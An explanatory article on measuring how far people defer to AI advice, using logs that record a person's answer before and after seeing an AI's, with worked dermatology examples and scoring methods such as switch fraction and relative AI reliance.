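# Measuring deference to AI advice with forced-prediction logs, and the evidence on automation complacency

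## What deference to AI is, and why agreement alone does not show it

In a forced-prediction log, a person must commit to an answer before seeing an AI system's answer to the same question. The log is used to measure deference, which here means adopting the AI's answer because the AI gave it, rather than reaching the same answer independently. The name is just descriptive, and research papers usually call the arrangement two-stage or sequential decision-making, or a judge-advisor system. Researchers in a neighbouring field study automation complacency, the habit of checking a machine too little because it usually works.

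Deference to AI advice and automation complacency both concern a common arrangement in which an AI recommends and a person decides. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for this arrangement. It keeps a human in control, and the person and machine together might do better than either would alone. The paper adds that in many studies the pair did worse than the AI by itself. For either reason to hold, the person has to contribute some judgment of their own, and ordinary records are a poor guide to whether they do.

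Suppose a dermatologist is looking at a photograph of a mole. An AI classifier's result, "benign", appears beside the photograph on her screen, and she enters "benign" in the patient's file. She may have studied the border and colour and would have written the same word without seeing the result. She may have been leaning towards a biopsy and dropped the idea when she saw it. Or she may never have formed a view of her own. The file is identical in all three cases. If the mole later proves malignant, the hospital learns that the doctor and the classifier were both wrong, but still not whether the classifier's result influenced her.

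Collecting more files does not help much, because doctors who defer at very different rates can have the same agreement rate. Suppose two doctors, Anna and Ben, each end up agreeing with the classifier on 90 moles out of 100. Anna initially disagreed with it on ten moles and kept her own opinion on all of them. Ben initially disagreed on 40 and changed his answer to match the classifier's on 30 of them.

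In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to studies that only count how often people accept an AI's output. Guo and colleagues account for the objection by defining a person's reliance level as the chance that they choose the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The level is undefined when the two match. By that definition, Anna's level is zero and Ben's is 75 per cent.

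A good deal of published work still classifies behaviour using only the advice and the final answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about ten did this. Someone who was already wrong, received wrong advice and stayed wrong is then counted as over-relying on the AI, even though the advice may have had no effect on their answer.

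### The five fields of the log

The remedy is to record the person's answer before the advice appears. A usable log needs five fields, filled in below for one of Ben's moles.

| Field | Entry | What the entry is for |
|---|---|---|
| Initial judgment | Suspicious | Establishes whether person and AI differed before the advice |
| Confidence | 4 out of 7 | Separates a firm opinion from a near-guess |
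| Advice | Benign | Fixes what the person saw |
| Final judgment | Benign | Shows whether the person moved |
| Outcome | Malignant, on biopsy | Settles who was right |

Ben's row contains a switch, which means that his initial judgment differed from the advice and his final judgment matched it. An ordinary file would not show the switch, because it records only the advice and the final judgment ("AI: benign, doctor: benign").

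Experimenters already routinely collect most of this. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted to show that they had read it. After that, they made a final prediction and rated their confidence again.

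That second rating is worth copying because advice can affect people without changing their answer. If a doctor answers "benign" with confidence 3 out of 7, then repeats it at 7 after the classifier also says "benign", the advice may well have affected her, and she might now skip a second look. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreement with an AI's conclusion reduced people's scrutiny of its reasoning. So the advice may have influenced people even in rows where they agreed with the AI from the start, though those rows can't show whether they would have switched to its answer had they disagreed.

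A switch does not quite prove deference either. Ben might see "benign", go back to the photograph, notice a regular border he had missed, and change his mind for a reason he could defend to a colleague. The advice would have prompted the change, but he would not have adopted the answer merely because the classifier gave it. There seems to be a real difference between relying on the AI and using it as a prompt to look again. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on the AI tended to use its explanations more in their decisions (a small correlation, r = 0.26), whereas those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying less on the AI. The five fields alone cannot distinguish between these reasons for a switch, but they narrow the search from all cases where the person and the AI ended up agreeing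 to those where the person changed their answer.

### Where the design comes from

Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced this design, the judge-advisor system, to study how people use advice from other people. It was only later used with AI. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains that they saw a gap between research on group decisions, which mostly dealt with equal partners, and research on individual decisions, which left other people out. Neither covered a patient consulting a doctor or a manager consulting staff, who hears someone else's opinion but is solely responsible for the decision. In the experiment, a "judge" forms an initial opinion without outside influence, receives a recommendation from at least one "advisor", and then gives a final judgment. To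 measure how much of the advice the judge took, researchers divide the distance between the judge's two answers by the distance between the first answer and the advice.

One of the most robust findings from this research is that judges tend to give advice too little weight and their own opinion too much, a pattern psychologists call egocentric discounting. Treffenstädt reports that it holds for both novices and experts. It appeared even when the advice was a statistical forecast better than the judge's own and the judge received feedback on the results. One explanation is that people can inspect the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the adviser's; another is that they overrate themselves. We therefore can't assume in advance that people will defer heavily when the adviser is an AI.

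Swapping in an AI required little change to the procedure, because the "adviser" in many of the older experiments was already just computer-generated numbers or advice saved from a previous study. The social reasons for taking advice may not carry over. Some of the researchers Treffenstädt discusses suspect that judges accept a token amount of human advice to avoid offending the adviser, who might otherwise stop helping. Judges have no obvious reason to do this with an AI such as a mole classifier.

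Ibrahim and colleagues date the surge in AI studies of this kind to around 2020, with most using models that predict a single label. The two-step form is now close to standard in one part of the field. In 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, people answered before they saw the advice. That figure somewhat overstates how common the design is, because the reviewers excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. The findings of these experiments also call for caution, because 20 of the 22 used novices, often crowd workers, rather than the professionals whose judgment people worry about, and seven used a simulated AI.

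A forced-prediction log also suits some uses of AI better than others. Whether a mole is benign has a definite answer, and a doctor can write one down before looking at the classifier's. Someone drafting a contract with a chatbot over forty messages has no single point at which to do this. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that in such conversations the model also influences how the user frames the problem, and the user's and model's contributions become hard to separate. A log can still cover definite questions within such work, such as whether a clause is enforceable, but it can't cover all of the work.

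### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

*Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A questionnaire about trust costs far less than a log, but it doesn't measure reliance. The review defines trust as the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator can trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have the time to engage it. A claims handler who thinks poorly of a fraud-detection model may still follow it all day because her quota leaves no time for anything else.

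The available evidence supports treating self-reported reliance and actual behaviour separately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's self-reported reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. An employer can therefore learn something from a trust survey about what staff do with AI advice, but most of the variation in their behaviour remains unexplained.

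Over-reliance, in its strict sense, is giving up a correct initial judgment for wrong advice, as Ben did with the mole in the table. Many papers use the word more loosely for any acceptance of wrong advice. Under-reliance is keeping a wrong initial judgment when the advice was correct. If the mole had been harmless and Ben had stuck to "suspicious", the patient would have had a needless biopsy. Lee and See describe paper-mill operators who undermined the benefit of automated controllers by rejecting them.

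Two further terms describe how a person handles the evidence. Automation bias is relying on an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. A doctor who reads a classifier's "benign" label and never examines the mole's border shows automation bias, even when the classifier is right. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. It can cause harm even if no one accepts a piece of bad advice. Lee and See recount the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not catch the fault or intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

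Researchers long treated automation complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) explained both in terms of attention. In that account, complacency arises when a person has several things to do at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, so it depends at least as much on workload as on character.

Deferring to AI can be sound even when it sometimes leads to errors. Suppose a junior doctor is right about seven moles in ten and works with a classifier that is right about nine in ten. If she knows nothing else about a case, she will do better to take the classifier's answer whenever the two conflict. Some of those switches will be to wrong answers, and the log will record each as over-reliance, but her policy is still sound. Guo and colleagues therefore judge over-reliance against a rational decision-maker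 with the same information, not against a standard of never accepting a wrong answer. Judging whether a habit of deferring is poor requires many rows of the log, since one bad row shows only that a single decision went wrong.

### Three things "erosion of judgment" can mean

People who fear that AI erodes human judgment may mean different changes, and the forced-prediction log detects some of them better than others.

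A person may accept more and more advice regardless of its quality. The initial judgment, the advice and the final judgment together show whether the person is switching more often. The outcome is needed to show whether they can still tell good advice from bad, an ability known as discrimination. How often people accept advice can change without a change in their discrimination. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a test of three interventions meant to improve people's use of language models. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some set-ups, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and adding friction could make people more reluctant to accept any advice without making them better at spotting bad advice. A rise in switching could likewise mean that a person accepts all advice more readily, or that they are responding reasonably to a model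 that has improved.

Checking less is a different change, and the five fields detect it poorly because none of them records whether the doctor enlarged the photograph or opened the patient's history. When the AI is right, a doctor who checks everything and one who checks nothing can produce identical rows. The difference is likely to show only when the AI is wrong, which is rare with a good classifier. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking behaviour such as clicks on sources, because heavy reliance with little verification may be a warning sign even when the usual scores look healthy. Measuring checking would mean adding a field to the log or planting errors to see who catches them.

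The last possibility is that a person becomes less accurate unaided, which researchers call deskilling when it follows from relying on a tool. The evidence for this comes from comparing initial judgments with outcomes, and the advice and final judgment on the same case hardly matter. Recording confidence also helps, because a doctor whose accuracy falls while her confidence stays the same has not noticed the change. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure in a particular instance, from over-dependence, a lasting pattern of substituting the machine for one's own judgment. Either can occur without the other, and both can lead to deskilling.

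These changes don't always occur together, and the record of final answers can even be misleading. Suppose Ben spends a year learning from the classifier's results. His initial judgments improve and conflict with the classifier less often, so his final answers match it on 97 moles in 100 instead of 90. A hospital that tracked only agreement might conclude that he had stopped thinking for himself, but comparing his initial judgments with the biopsy results would show that he had become better at diagnosing moles.

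## How to build the log, from the sealed answer to the known outcome

Comparing Ben's initial judgments with biopsy results works only if he recorded those judgments at the time and nobody could change them later. He also needs to have answered a yes-or-no question that a biopsy can settle, such as "Would a pathologist find melanoma in this mole today?" A biopsy can't settle "Is this mole worrying?" because a mole can be worth worrying about and still turn out to be harmless.

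The classifier has to answer the same question as Ben. If he records whether he would order a biopsy while the classifier predicts whether the mole is malignant, their answers can differ even when he agrees with the prediction, since a careful doctor may biopsy a mole she thinks is probably harmless. A log with vague or mismatched questions can still show that people changed their answers after seeing the AI's, but nobody could tell later whether the changes were improvements.

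### Sealing the first answer

Ben enters his answer, and the software stores it with the time and blocks any edits before it reveals the classifier's result. Without this step, the log can't show whether he changed his answer after seeing the result. The time stamp is needed to check that he answered before seeing the advice and how long he took.

Asking Ben afterwards what he had first thought would be unreliable, because people are bad at remembering which thoughts were theirs. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people come up with ideas for problems such as ocean plastic and then write a sentence about each idea, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes without. A week later, participants correctly identified the source of an idea 65.8 per cent of the time. The researchers' statistical model estimated accuracy at 92.4 per cent when people had done both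 steps alone, but only 37.7 per cent when the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence. In the second case, people mostly credited themselves with the chatbot's ideas. A doctor who takes a classifier's answer and supplies her own reasons for it is in much the same position, although diagnosing a mole is a different task and a week is a long gap.

Having to answer first may also change how Ben thinks about the mole, which is a separate problem for the method.

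### Why confidence is worth a field

Cohen, Feng and colleagues gave 27 master's students visual puzzles, each with eight possible answers, in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). The students chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw an AI's answer and could then revise their own. In the 206 trials where the student and the AI initially disagreed, each extra point of confidence was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of adopting the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75).

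Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A student with a 75 per cent chance of adopting the AI's answer has odds of 3 to 1. If she were one point more confident, her odds would be 1.74 to 1, a chance of about 64 per cent. Over the whole scale, the share of trials in which students adopted the AI's answer fell from 81.8 per cent when their confidence was 1 to 35.9 per cent when it was 5.

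Without confidence ratings, a log doesn't show whether someone gave up a guess or an answer they were sure of. Suppose Ben switches to the classifier's answer on 30 moles in 100 one year and 40 the next. If the extra switches all come from low-confidence answers, he may have seen more difficult moles that year, but if they come from answers he was sure of, his attitude to the classifier has probably changed.

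Cohen and colleagues ran this analysis after the fact and call it exploratory. They point out that confident students weren't necessarily using the AI better, because keeping their own answer helps only when the AI is wrong. The finding is a good reason to record confidence, but it doesn't justify counting resistance to the AI's advice as skill.

### Saving the advice exactly as it appeared

The log should hold the advice Ben saw, including any explanation or probability displayed with it, along with the model's name, exact version and settings. For a chatbot, it should also hold the prompt. Running the model again later is a poor substitute for saving the advice. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini gave different outputs to identical prompts roughly a quarter of the time, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness.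 Many of those differences may have been in wording only, but an analyst who had kept only the prompt couldn't check whether a new output matched the advice Ben saw.

Recording the model's everyday name isn't enough either, because a provider can change the model behind it. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites an older finding that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent between March and June 2023. If a log had used only the label "GPT-4" for those months, a user who sensibly grew more sceptical would have seemed to lose trust in a reliable adviser.

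Researchers often fail to record details of the model they used. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a review of 246 radiology papers, found that 27.6 per cent gave the exact model version and 35.8 per cent the date of access. Sometimes the details aren't available. In *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions*, researchers used free public chat sites, which displayed a model name but not the sampling settings. Anyone logging advice from such a site should at least keep the full text, the displayed name and the date.

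If the advice comes in parts, it helps to reveal them one at a time. Cohen and colleagues showed students the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after the answer and stayed about level, at 48.8 per cent, after the explanation. Average confidence barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. If the students had seen both together, the researchers would have seen both accuracy and confidence rise, and might well have credited the explanation with the gain in accuracy.

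### The final judgment, and a reason for it

Ben now answers the same question again and gives a new confidence rating. Without this second answer, the log shows how accurate he and the classifier are separately, but not whether the classifier influenced him. If his action differs from what he believes, for example because the patient insists on a biopsy, the log needs a separate entry for the action.

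A sixth field, for the reason behind any change, helps separate deference from a second look prompted by the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes a study in which radiology residents read mammograms, saw an AI's output and could then revise their readings. When they changed the BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks, their answers were split fairly evenly between having missed something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was greater trust in the AI. These answers are weaker evidence than the switches themselves, because people don't always know why they changed their minds and "I noticed something I had missed" is the more flattering explanation.

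### Outcomes that arrive late, or never

A biopsy result may take days, and a mole left in place may need to be watched for a year. Until the outcome is known, the log should mark the row as pending, give a date for checking it, and distinguish it from rows whose outcome nobody will ever learn. If an analyst scores only the rows that have results so far, those will mostly be moles that someone chose to remove.

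That choice causes a deeper problem, because the final judgment often determines whether anyone finds out the truth. When Ben switches from "suspicious" to "benign", usually nobody does a biopsy. The row in the earlier table has an outcome only because someone did one anyway. So the switches that matter most for over-reliance often have no known outcome. A clinic could re-examine a random sample of the moles its doctors called benign, which would at least show how many mistakes the ordinary records miss.

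*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release arrested people on a signature or require cash bail. If the judge required bail, nobody learned what the person would have done if released without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The researchers addressed it by randomising whether the judge saw a risk-scoring formula's recommendation.

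Some made-up numbers show why this helps. Suppose a court randomly divides 200 arrestees into two groups of 100:

- Without the recommendation, the judge releases 70 people on a signature. Of these, 56 behave well and 14 do not.
- With the recommendation, the judge releases 72. Of these, 60 behave well and 12 do not.

The judge's visible errors are the 14 and the 12. The hidden errors are the people who had to post bail but would have behaved well without it. If N people in each group would have behaved well on release, there are N − 56 hidden errors without the recommendation and N − 60 with it, which brings total errors to N − 42 and N − 48. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so the judge made about six fewer errors with the recommendation. The calculation assumes that the recommendation affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision.

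In the real trial, the judge agreed with the formula's recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases after seeing it and 69.9 per cent without seeing it, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the decisions. A log can use the same method by withholding the advice on a random share of cases. That would show whether advice improves decisions overall, but not whether any particular switch was right.

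### "Truth" that an AI helped to write

Some questions have no objective test, so the outcome field has to hold another person's verdict. If that person saw the AI's answer first, the log will tend to overstate how often deferring to the AI was right. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers tag the themes in quotations from community conversations, with or without suggestions from a language model. They then treated the workers' majority verdicts as the truth and calculated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's tags that were right with the share of the right tags it found. GPT-4's tags scored 0.47 against the verdicts of people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against the verdicts of people who had seen its suggestions.

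A forced-prediction log that used labels of the second kind would count many sound disagreements with the AI as errors. The effect is probably largest for tasks like this one, where unaided workers often disagreed with each other, but it isn't limited to matters of taste. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites work in which suggested labels made annotators less accurate when the model was wrong. Whoever supplies the outcome should therefore see neither the AI's advice nor Ben's answers.

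### Choosing which cases go in

If Ben chooses when to open the log, he will probably use it on quiet afternoons, for moles he finds easy or expects to get right. Selection can bias the results even when the reasons for it are practical. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in Germany could choose for each examination whether to use an AI-supported viewer. Their worklist already showed which examinations the AI had tagged as normal. Some radiologists read all of those in the AI viewer, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because it made joint review with colleagues easier. A simple comparison would have compared mostly healthy scans read with AI to more doubtful ones read without it, so the researchers had to change their analysis plan. The same worklist would also invalidate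 a forced-prediction log, because the radiologists could see whether the AI had tagged a scan as normal before they opened it.

Logging every case removes this kind of selection, but it takes time. If Ben sees 2,000 moles a year and each entry takes an extra 20 seconds, he will spend about 11 hours a year on the log and may start to rush. Logging a random sample of one mole in ten takes just over an hour, but the sample will contain few cases where the advice is wrong, which are the most informative. If the classifier is right nine times in ten, a sample of 200 moles will include only about 20 such cases. If Ben's initial judgment was correct in 15 of them, a single decision changes his over-reliance rate by nearly seven percentage points.

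For one busy doctor, a full log for a few weeks may be more useful than a thin sample over a year, unless the aim is to detect slow change. A large department can sample because it can pool many doctors' rows. It can also sample difficult cases more heavily if it knows the chance of drawing each one. In the totals, a mole with a one-in-two chance of being drawn then counts as two, and one with a one-in-twenty chance counts as twenty. Planting errors also gets more wrong advice into the log.

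In each of these designs, the software should make the draw before Ben sees the case and record any entry he skips. If he skips mostly when the waiting room is full, the log will miss the hours when he is most tempted to accept whatever the classifier suggests.

The stopping rule also affects what the log can measure. Cohen and colleagues ended each of their two blocks of puzzles once a student had disagreed with the AI four times. This produced plenty of disagreements without tiring anyone, and the analysis included 206 of a possible 216. But almost every student contributed close to the maximum of eight, so we can learn very little from these counts about who disagreed with the AI more often.

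### Careless first answers

The weakest part of the design is that Ben knows he can change his first answer. He can click "benign" without looking, wait for the classifier and then answer properly. The log will record a switch whenever the classifier's answer is "suspicious" and he accepts it, even though he had no opinion to change. His initial accuracy will also fall, and an analyst might mistake this for a loss of skill.

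Response time is the easiest check. An answer entered two seconds after the photograph loads probably doesn't reflect an examination of the mole's border, but an expert can be both quick and right, so Ben's time should be compared with his usual pace on similar moles. Repeated answers and unvarying confidence ratings are also warning signs. Zindulka and colleagues removed ten people from their study for failings such as typing "no idea" or submitting the same text every time. They also logged attempts to paste text and switches to another browser tab. In a forced-prediction log, these records could reveal that someone consulted a different AI before giving an "unaided" answer.

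Another check is whether initial judgments beat chance. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students' first answers were right 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random clicking. The students found the puzzles hard, but as a group they were clearly trying.

Pay can encourage effort on the first answer if it rewards that answer's accuracy. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowd workers making decisions with AI. In 41 of them, the researchers mentioned a base payment and no bonus, which gives workers little reason to think hard at any stage. Bonuses for accuracy don't necessarily help with the first answer. One study in the review paid a dollar if the final prediction on a randomly chosen task was correct, and another paid five cents for a correct final prediction and deducted two for a wrong one. Under either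 scheme, a worker could leave all the thinking until the AI had answered. It would be better to pay for correct initial judgments on randomly chosen rows. If initial accuracy jumps when this bonus begins, the earlier entries were probably careless.

Another reviewed study calculated its bonuses with the Brier score, which can reward honest confidence as well as correct answers. The person states a probability, and the penalty is the squared gap between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose Ben thinks a mole has a 70 per cent chance of being malignant. His expected penalty is lowest if he enters the 70 per cent he believes, at 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. It rises to 0.30 if he exaggerates and enters 100 per cent, and to 0.25 if he hedges at 50 per cent.

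It is uncertain how much incentives change behaviour. Kaur and colleagues found only 12 papers that discussed the effects of their incentives. In one, rewards affected over-reliance, while in another the amount at stake made no difference to people's trust in a model. A hospital is also unlikely to pay its doctors for each mole they assess, so the log will usually have to rely mainly on timing and comparison with chance.

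### Why chat is harder to log

A classifier gives one answer to one question, but a conversation with a chatbot may contain a dozen suggestions, some of them replies to half-formed questions, and the person may have opened the chat because they had no answer yet. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) examines 315 conversations between university students and ChatGPT during science, economics and public health quizzes in autumn 2023. Because the students were still learning the material, the researchers didn't assume that they had an initial answer. They classified each conversation by whether the chatbot was correct, whether its reply was relevant, whether the student followed it and whether the student's final answer was right.

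This describes what happened, but it can't measure deference. In 65 conversations (20.6 per cent), the chatbot gave a correct and relevant answer, and the student followed it and got the question right. Zheng and colleagues call this "appropriate reliance", though some of those students may already have known how to solve the problem.

Even "followed" is hard to define. In two of the paper's examples, a student asks for the formula relating heat to entropy, and the chatbot correctly replies that the change in entropy is heat divided by temperature. One student correctly answers 100/293, while the other answers 100/20, apparently having left the temperature in Celsius. The paper classifies the second student as having followed correct advice and still failed, yet its explanation describes the student as not having followed it. Another model, GPT-4o, did most of the labelling. It agreed with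 human labels more than 85 per cent of the time, but the researchers had only 30 hand-labelled conversations and used a few of those as examples for the model.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip. They made the problem more manageable by offering everyone the same pre-written ChatGPT response for each event. They measured reliance as the similarity between a person's plan and that response, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among plans by people who had asked for the advice, 53 per cent scored above 0.8, compared with 5 per cent of plans by people who had declined it. The second figure provides a baseline, because two sensible plans for a camping trip will overlap anyway. People who chose to ask may also have differed from those who didn't, so in a second experiment,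 with 300 people, they assigned the advice at random. The figures were then 25 and 1 per cent.

The participants never wrote a plan before seeing the advice for the same event, so the similarity score can't show how much of their own plan any of them gave up. They did rate their confidence in themselves and in the AI beforehand. In the first experiment, those who were less confident in themselves, or more confident in the AI, asked for advice more often and followed it more closely. A log could usefully record both ratings. As the outcome measure, Colombatto and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how complete the plans were, but GPT-4 had also written the advice, so it might have given higher ratings to plans copied from it.

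The most practical solution may be to log a single decision before and after an unrestricted conversation. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants decided whether to approve a budget that an expert had recommended, talked to an AI assistant, and then decided again. The assistant argued that the budget was too high but never recommended a decision, so the researchers counted a change from approval to rejection as following its advice. Someone drafting a contract could similarly write down whether they think a clause is enforceable before opening the chat and again after closing it.

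Some teachers present the first half of this procedure as a habit for anyone who uses AI. In Panaversity's *The Prediction Lock*, an online exercise, students receive a short puzzle, such as why a retailer's online sales fell 15 per cent while its marketing budget rose 20 per cent. Before using an AI tool, they write a diagnosis, ten questions ranked by usefulness and a predicted answer to each, then time-stamp and submit the document. Afterwards they put their top five questions to Claude and ChatGPT and note whether they accept, reject or modify each reply, with a one-sentence reason. The template has no space for what caused the fall in sales, and the student asks an AI to grade the questions. Someone adopting the habit for their own work would also need to record the outcome, because otherwise the log would show how often they deferred to the AI but not whether they were right to.

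## Scoring agreement, switching and the weight given to advice

Researchers summarize a log like this with a few scores that sound alike but can differ widely on the same data. Suppose a third dermatologist, Carla, has logged 200 moles, all with biopsy results. For each mole, she and the classifier predicted, yes or no, whether a pathologist would find melanoma.

| Before the advice | Moles | Carla switched | Carla right at the end |
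|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 112 | 0 | 112 |
| Carla right, classifier wrong | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| Carla wrong, classifier right | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 50 | 162 |

There were only two possible answers, so Carla's answer matched the classifier's whenever both were right or both were wrong. She never changed an answer that matched the classifier's.

### Agreement and switching

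The agreement fraction is the share of entries in which the person's answer matches the AI's. Carla's was 62 per cent before she saw the advice (124 of 200) and 87 per cent afterwards (174 of 200), because she switched to the AI's answer on 50 moles. She therefore changed her answer on only a quarter of the moles, but a manager who saw only the second figure might think she had let the classifier decide most of them.

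The switch fraction is the number of switches divided by the number of initial disagreements. Carla initially disagreed with the classifier on 76 moles and switched on 50, so her switch fraction is 66 per cent. Guo and colleagues call this quantity the reliance level. Of these scores, it is probably the closest to what people mean by how readily someone defers, because it excludes the moles on which Carla initially agreed with the classifier.

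Some papers divide by all decisions instead. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) defines the switching rate as the probability that AI assistance changes a worker's decision, which for Carla is 50 out of 200, or 25 per cent. The paper also relates this rate to accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, every change turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, so the switching rate is the share of decisions in which exactly one of the two answers was right. Carla was right on 70 per cent of moles at first, on 81 per cent at the end, and on 63 per cent both times. She was therefore right only at first on 7 per cent (70 − 63) and only at the end on 18 per cent (81 − 63), which add up to 25 per cent. An analyst can use this calculation to check a log for data-entry mistakes.

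The drawback of dividing by all decisions is that the result depends on how often the person and the AI disagree. A doctor who disagrees with the classifier on 10 moles in 100 and always defers has a switching rate of 10 per cent, while one who disagrees on 60 and defers on half of those has a rate of 30 per cent. Readers therefore need to check the denominator before comparing studies. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants switched 42.9 per cent of the time, counting only trials in which the AI disagreed with their first choice. That figure is comparable to Carla's 66 per cent, which also counts only disagreements, rather than her 25 per cent, which counts all decisions.

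Agreement can also understate a large change in behaviour. In one of the tasks in *More Isn't Always Better*, final agreement was 94 per cent when the AIs were unanimous and 85 per cent when some dissented, while the switch fraction fell from 67 to 38 per cent. Most people's initial answers already matched the advice, which kept final agreement high in both conditions.

*The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of people labelling news articles with help from GPT, reports a similar result. Detailed explanations did not significantly change how often people's final labels matched the AI's, but after the researchers adjusted for initial agreement, the odds of a final match were 3.29 times as high with detailed explanations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.30 to 8.36). The size of the effect is very uncertain because the interval is wide and only 51 decisions in the study changed.

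If a log covers several people, the analyst must also decide whether to pool their entries. In the earlier example, Anna switched on none of her ten disagreements and Ben on 30 of his 40. Their pooled switch fraction is 30 out of 50, or 60 per cent, but the average of their two fractions is 37.5 per cent. The pooled figure describes the decisions patients received, while the average describes the doctors. Where possible, *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of several datasets, calculates a rate for each participant and then averages the rates.

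### Separating good switches from bad ones

Carla's switch fraction doesn't show whether she was right to switch. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed splitting the disagreements by who was right and scoring each group separately:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the number of correct switches divided by the number of cases in which the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Carla's is 36 ÷ 48, or 75 per cent.
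- **Relative self-reliance** is the number of correct answers the person kept divided by the number of cases in which the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. Carla's is 14 ÷ 28, or 50 per cent.

A perfect judge of advice would score 100 per cent on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Either score alone can be misleading, because a doctor who copies every answer from the classifier gets 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second, and a doctor who ignores it gets the reverse. Carla accepted the classifier's answer in 75 per cent of the disagreements where it was right and 50 per cent of those where it was wrong, so she seems to have had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Separating that ability from her general readiness to switch requires signal detection theory, and judging whether she switched as often as she should have requires a rational benchmark.

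Carla started with 140 right answers out of 200, gained 36 by switching and lost 14, which left her with 162, or 81 per cent. The classifier alone was right on 160, or 80 per cent. Her final answers were right on 14 moles that the classifier got wrong, and wrong on 12 that it got right. Doctor and classifier together therefore did better than either one alone, but the margin over the classifier was two moles in 200, which could easily be luck.

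Only 76 of Carla's 200 moles count towards either of Schemmer and colleagues' scores, and her relative self-reliance is calculated from just 28. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives both formulas as counts of eligible cases. If a person has no eligible cases for a score, for example because they were never right when the AI was wrong, that score is undefined, and an analyst should leave it blank instead of entering a zero.

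The other 124 moles are excluded because we can't infer reliance when the initial judgment and the advice match, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) argue in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*.

With more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree. Suppose Carla diagnoses a rash as eczema, the classifier suggests psoriasis, and the patient has ringworm. If she switches to psoriasis, her decision counts toward the switch fraction but not toward either of Schemmer and colleagues' scores. A log of such diagnoses could therefore contain a lot of deference that affects neither score.

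### One log, three rates of over-reliance

Researchers have not settled on a set of measures. Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 experiments in their review into three "views" of appropriate reliance. Ten take the "traditional" view, based only on the advice and the final answer. Ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, and two take a "dominance" view, based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

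The same behaviour has a different name under each view. When a person starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's correct one, this is "appropriate reliance" in the traditional view, "correct AI reliance" in Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. A reader who searched the literature for over-reliance would therefore also find cases where people used the system as its designers hoped.

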